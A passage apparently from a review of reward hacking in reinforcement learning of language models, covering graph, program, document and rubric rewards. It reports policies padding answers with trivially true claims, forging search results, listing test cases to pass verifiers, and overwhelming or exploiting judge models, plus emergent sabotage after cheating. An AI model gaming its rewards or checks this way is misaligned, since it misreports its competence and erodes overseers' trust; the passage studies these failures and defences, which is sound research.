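When a reward checks whole claims, a policy can use a different kind of padding, adding claims that are obviously true. Suppose a graph supports two of an answer's four claims. Adding four obvious ones, such as "rotavirus is a virus", raises the supported share from 50% to 75% without improving the answer. *Lung-R1* bases a quarter of its reward on this kind of share.

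A policy that searches a graph can also forge the results. *Efficient and Transferable Agentic Knowledge Graph RAG via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a PPO run in which the policy was asked who directed the film *Inception*. The policy wrote a query and then, instead of waiting for the graph's response, wrote its own "result", which listed Christopher Nolan along with Barack Obama, Elon Musk, Albert Einstein and Michael Jordan. Its answer named the other four as Nolan's co-directors. The paper doesn't report how often this happened. A program can prevent it by taking search results only from the graph's server, never from the policy's own text.

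### Listing the test cases

A program that checks answers against examples will accept a list of the right answers as well as a general rule. In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) gave models descriptions of trains, some going east and some west, and asked for a rule that explains the direction. A good answer might be "a train goes east if it carries a red car". Some models wrote "train 0 goes east, train 1 goes east", and so on. GPT-5 once disguised such a list as a rule by writing that a train goes east if it has one of several cars, each identified by its number.

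Helff and colleagues caught these answers by renaming the trains and cars and checking the same answer again. A real rule, such as one about red cars, still works after the renaming, but a list of the old names fails. GPT-5 models and Olmo 3, which had trained on verifiable rewards, produced such lists. GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and Ministral, which had not, produced none. The lists became more common as the tasks got harder, with 40 in the easier ten levels and 458 in the harder ten. They also became more common when a model spent longer reasoning. GPT-5-mini wrote none at low reasoning effort, 32 at medium and 84 at high.

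These models differ in many ways besides their training rewards, so comparing them doesn't show what caused the difference. Helff and colleagues therefore trained two copies of one model with the same method and changed only the verifier. The gap between the reward and the score on renamed tasks began to grow midway through training with the ordinary check, but stayed near zero when the renamed check was the reward. This is the clearest evidence for any defence here, though it covers only one kind of task. Renaming would not catch the leap-year function that checks only for divisibility by four, because that function applies a general rule, even though the rule is wrong. Catching it requires a hidden test for a year such as 2100.

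### Saying less, or saying something else

Document checks mostly reward caution. Under the binary reward of Chen and colleagues, short answers and abstentions both score well, so a policy could game it by abstaining. Their policy abstained often, but it seems to have done so mostly on questions it was likely to get wrong. On PopQA, its accuracy on the questions it chose to answer was 40.2%, compared with 22.3% before training. On GPQA, a set of hard science questions, the same measure went up from 49.4% to 60.9%. Abstaining at random would have left both figures unchanged.

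Other versions of the reward led to worse behaviour. When the reward was the share of claims that no document contradicted, the policy wrote true statements that were less relevant to the question. Replacing the share of supported claims with a pass/fail threshold at 50% did not help either, because the reward still depended on style. Documents can show that a statement is true, but the policy is rewarded for relevance only if another part of the reward checks for it.

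### Persuading the judge model

Rubric rewards have two weak points, the criteria and the judge model that applies them. Mahmoud and colleagues measured how often a policy exploited the judge. At regular checkpoints, they took the criteria for which the training judge had newly given credit and calculated the share that three leading models all rejected. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the stronger GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science. Policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters exploited GPT-4o-mini about as much as the main policy, which had 7 billion.

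On HealthBench, the policy trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its improvement by step 450, while the policy trained with the strong judge was still improving at the end. But a strong judge doesn't fix faults in the criteria, such as those in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* that let easy items make up for missed essential ones.

Some tricks have little to do with the criteria. During training for *Gaia2* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents, an agent learned to put increasingly complicated code into its outputs, which overwhelmed the judge model and led it to accept wrong results. The paper reports that adding a general check of the output's style stopped the trick, but gives no rates.

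### Does gaming spread to other behaviour?

In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) gave a model information about ways to cheat on coding tasks, then trained it on tasks from Anthropic's production training. The model learned to cheat and also began to misbehave in ways that no reward had encouraged, such as cooperating with malicious users and attempting sabotage. Preventing the cheating avoided this other misbehaviour. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable also reduced it, even though the model still cheated, so the other misbehaviour seems to depend partly on how the model interprets cheating.

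It's unclear whether gaming a graph or a rubric has similar effects. A model that tampers with a test is plainly breaking a rule, while one that mentions too many diseases may only be learning a bad style. Arunkumar and colleagues found this milder kind of transfer, with the same padding appearing on new material. Helff and colleagues also found the shortcuts they studied in finished models, which suggests such habits can survive until release.

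### Penalties and caps

Some direct evidence supports drift penalties. In Chen and colleagues' test, a stronger penalty ended the short, uninformative answers. But the formula at the start of this section treats a rare good answer the same as a rare bad one with the same reward, so a penalty strong enough to block every trick would also block much of the improvement. Kansal and Jha list no drift penalty among their settings, and Stephen and Jha use a fairly large one, 0.12, without testing other values.

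Caps limit how much reward a model can get from a trick, as in Wang and Yu's reward for searching the graph. *Chart-RVR* (2025), on reasoning about charts, reports that a reward for longer reasoning led the policy to fill its answers with blank lines and unrelated characters. The team switched to partial rewards for passing certain lengths. Caps are less effective under GRPO than they seem, because the more padded of two answers still scores higher until both reach the cap.

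A precision term is a better remedy for padding, and Arunkumar and colleagues recommend it. For a medical path, the reward could measure the share of entities in the reasoning that are on the path. But this could penalise sound reasoning, because a good doctor also names diseases to rule them out, and those are not on the path. The term would work best if it applied only to the causes the answer finally accepts, but identifying them would probably require a judge model.

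### Changing or combining the checks

Yang and colleagues tried to make the rubric harder to game by ignoring a random part of its criteria at each step. They use the same selection for all answers to one question so that the scores stay comparable. The table gives Claude's scores for the 8-billion-parameter policy, in per cent, at their best and averaged over steps 400 to 600.

| Criteria ignored at each step | Medicine, best | Medicine, late | Science, best | Science, late |
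|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| About 30% | 30.9 | 29.2 | 69.4 | 56.8 |
| About 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 | 69.8 | 57.4 |

The method slows the decline but doesn't prevent it. In science, the ordinary run peaked 10 points above the best late average, so stopping at the right time would have helped more than ignoring criteria.

Part of the difficulty is that rubrics contain overlapping criteria. If three criteria all reward clear organisation and each has an independent 50% chance of being ignored, all three are ignored together only 12.5% of the time. Yang and colleagues therefore also group similar criteria and ignore them together, which further improved scores late in training. *RubricArmor* (2026) instead repairs faulty criteria before training begins.

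Combining checks helps only if they fail on different answers. Two checks that each accept 20% of bad answers will both accept only 4% if their errors are independent, but still 20% if they make the same errors. Mahmoud and colleagues found that their weak judge gave about seven times as much undeserved credit as the strong one, but for nearly the same mix of reasons. A second judge model may therefore add less protection than a program or a graph would, though none of these studies measures such a combination against a policy trained to pass both.

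### Testing before and during training

Developers can look for ways to game a reward before training a model. Arunkumar and colleagues wrote test explanations that were accurate, incomplete, padded or wrong, and counted how often each reward scored the worse of two explanations higher, counting ties as half an error. The error rate was 13% for recall alone, 21% for the other reward that encouraged padding, and 50% for checking only the decision. They also recorded whether each reward scored answers too high or too low on average. Together with a short trial run, these measures predicted which rewards would lead to padding, but not how much damage the padding would do. Four test answers to a single question would have exposed the reversal in the coverage reward.

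Judge models also need testing. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) plant known biases in a judge to study how easily a policy finds and exploits each one. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) examines which published tricks a policy learns against a given judge, so that developers can screen judges before training.

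Checks during training matter because the training reward can stay high while a model games it. In Yang and colleagues' medical run, the reward averaged 98% over the last 200 steps, although the stronger judge's score had fallen from its peak. Experts could do the stronger judge's job on a small sample. To detect a rise in undeserved credit from 29% to 44%, about how much the gap between the two judges grew in that run, they would need to make roughly 90 independent judgements at each of two checkpoints. At half an hour per judgement, the rate for the physicians in *ProMedical*, this would take 45 hours per checkpoint. A developer could do this a few times during training, but not every 20 steps.

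Mahmoud and colleagues offer a cheaper signal that needs no other judge. They put the rubric in the policy's prompt, have it write answers, and compare the average log-probability per token of those answers without the rubric ($\ell_{\text{prompt}}$) and with it ($\ell_{\text{cond}}$):

$$\Delta = \operatorname{mean}\big(\ell_{\text{prompt}} - \ell_{\text{cond}}\big)$$

A value near zero means that the policy already writes much as it would if it were shown the rubric. In all four main runs, $\Delta$ tracked the reference judges' score, with correlations between 0.91 and 0.97, and peaked within 100 steps of that score's peak. Developers could use it to decide when to stop training or when to pay for an expert audit. Because $\Delta$ measures progress towards the rubric, it can't detect what the rubric leaves out.

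### Are these rewards easier to game than learned reward models?

The case for graphs and programs is that people can inspect them. Anyone can work out from the coverage formula which wrong answers it rewards too highly, and a gate fixes the fault for every question at once. A learned reward model has millions or billions of weights, and its worst mistakes may be on answers that nobody has thought to test. Some programs leave very little to exploit. A policy can't get a proof checker to accept a false step, although it can still benefit from a badly stated theorem.

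On the other hand, simple rules can be exploited in simple ways, and a policy that finds one can use it on every question. A rule that scores path words also does not measure relevance, tone or safety. A reward model trained on people's choices measures some of these qualities, though imperfectly, which makes it harder to score well with an otherwise bad answer. Developers can also retrain the reward model on new labels for the policy's latest answers, whereas a graph changes only when someone edits it.

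None of these studies trains the same policy against a graph reward and a learned reward model and compares the damage, so which does more damage remains an open question. The distinction also matters less than it seems, because most rewards from documents and rubrics rely on a judge model, which is itself learned and has exploitable errors. Policies will probably over-optimise those rewards much as they do reward models. Developers who check a pure graph or program reward for loopholes have a better chance of finding them before the policy does.
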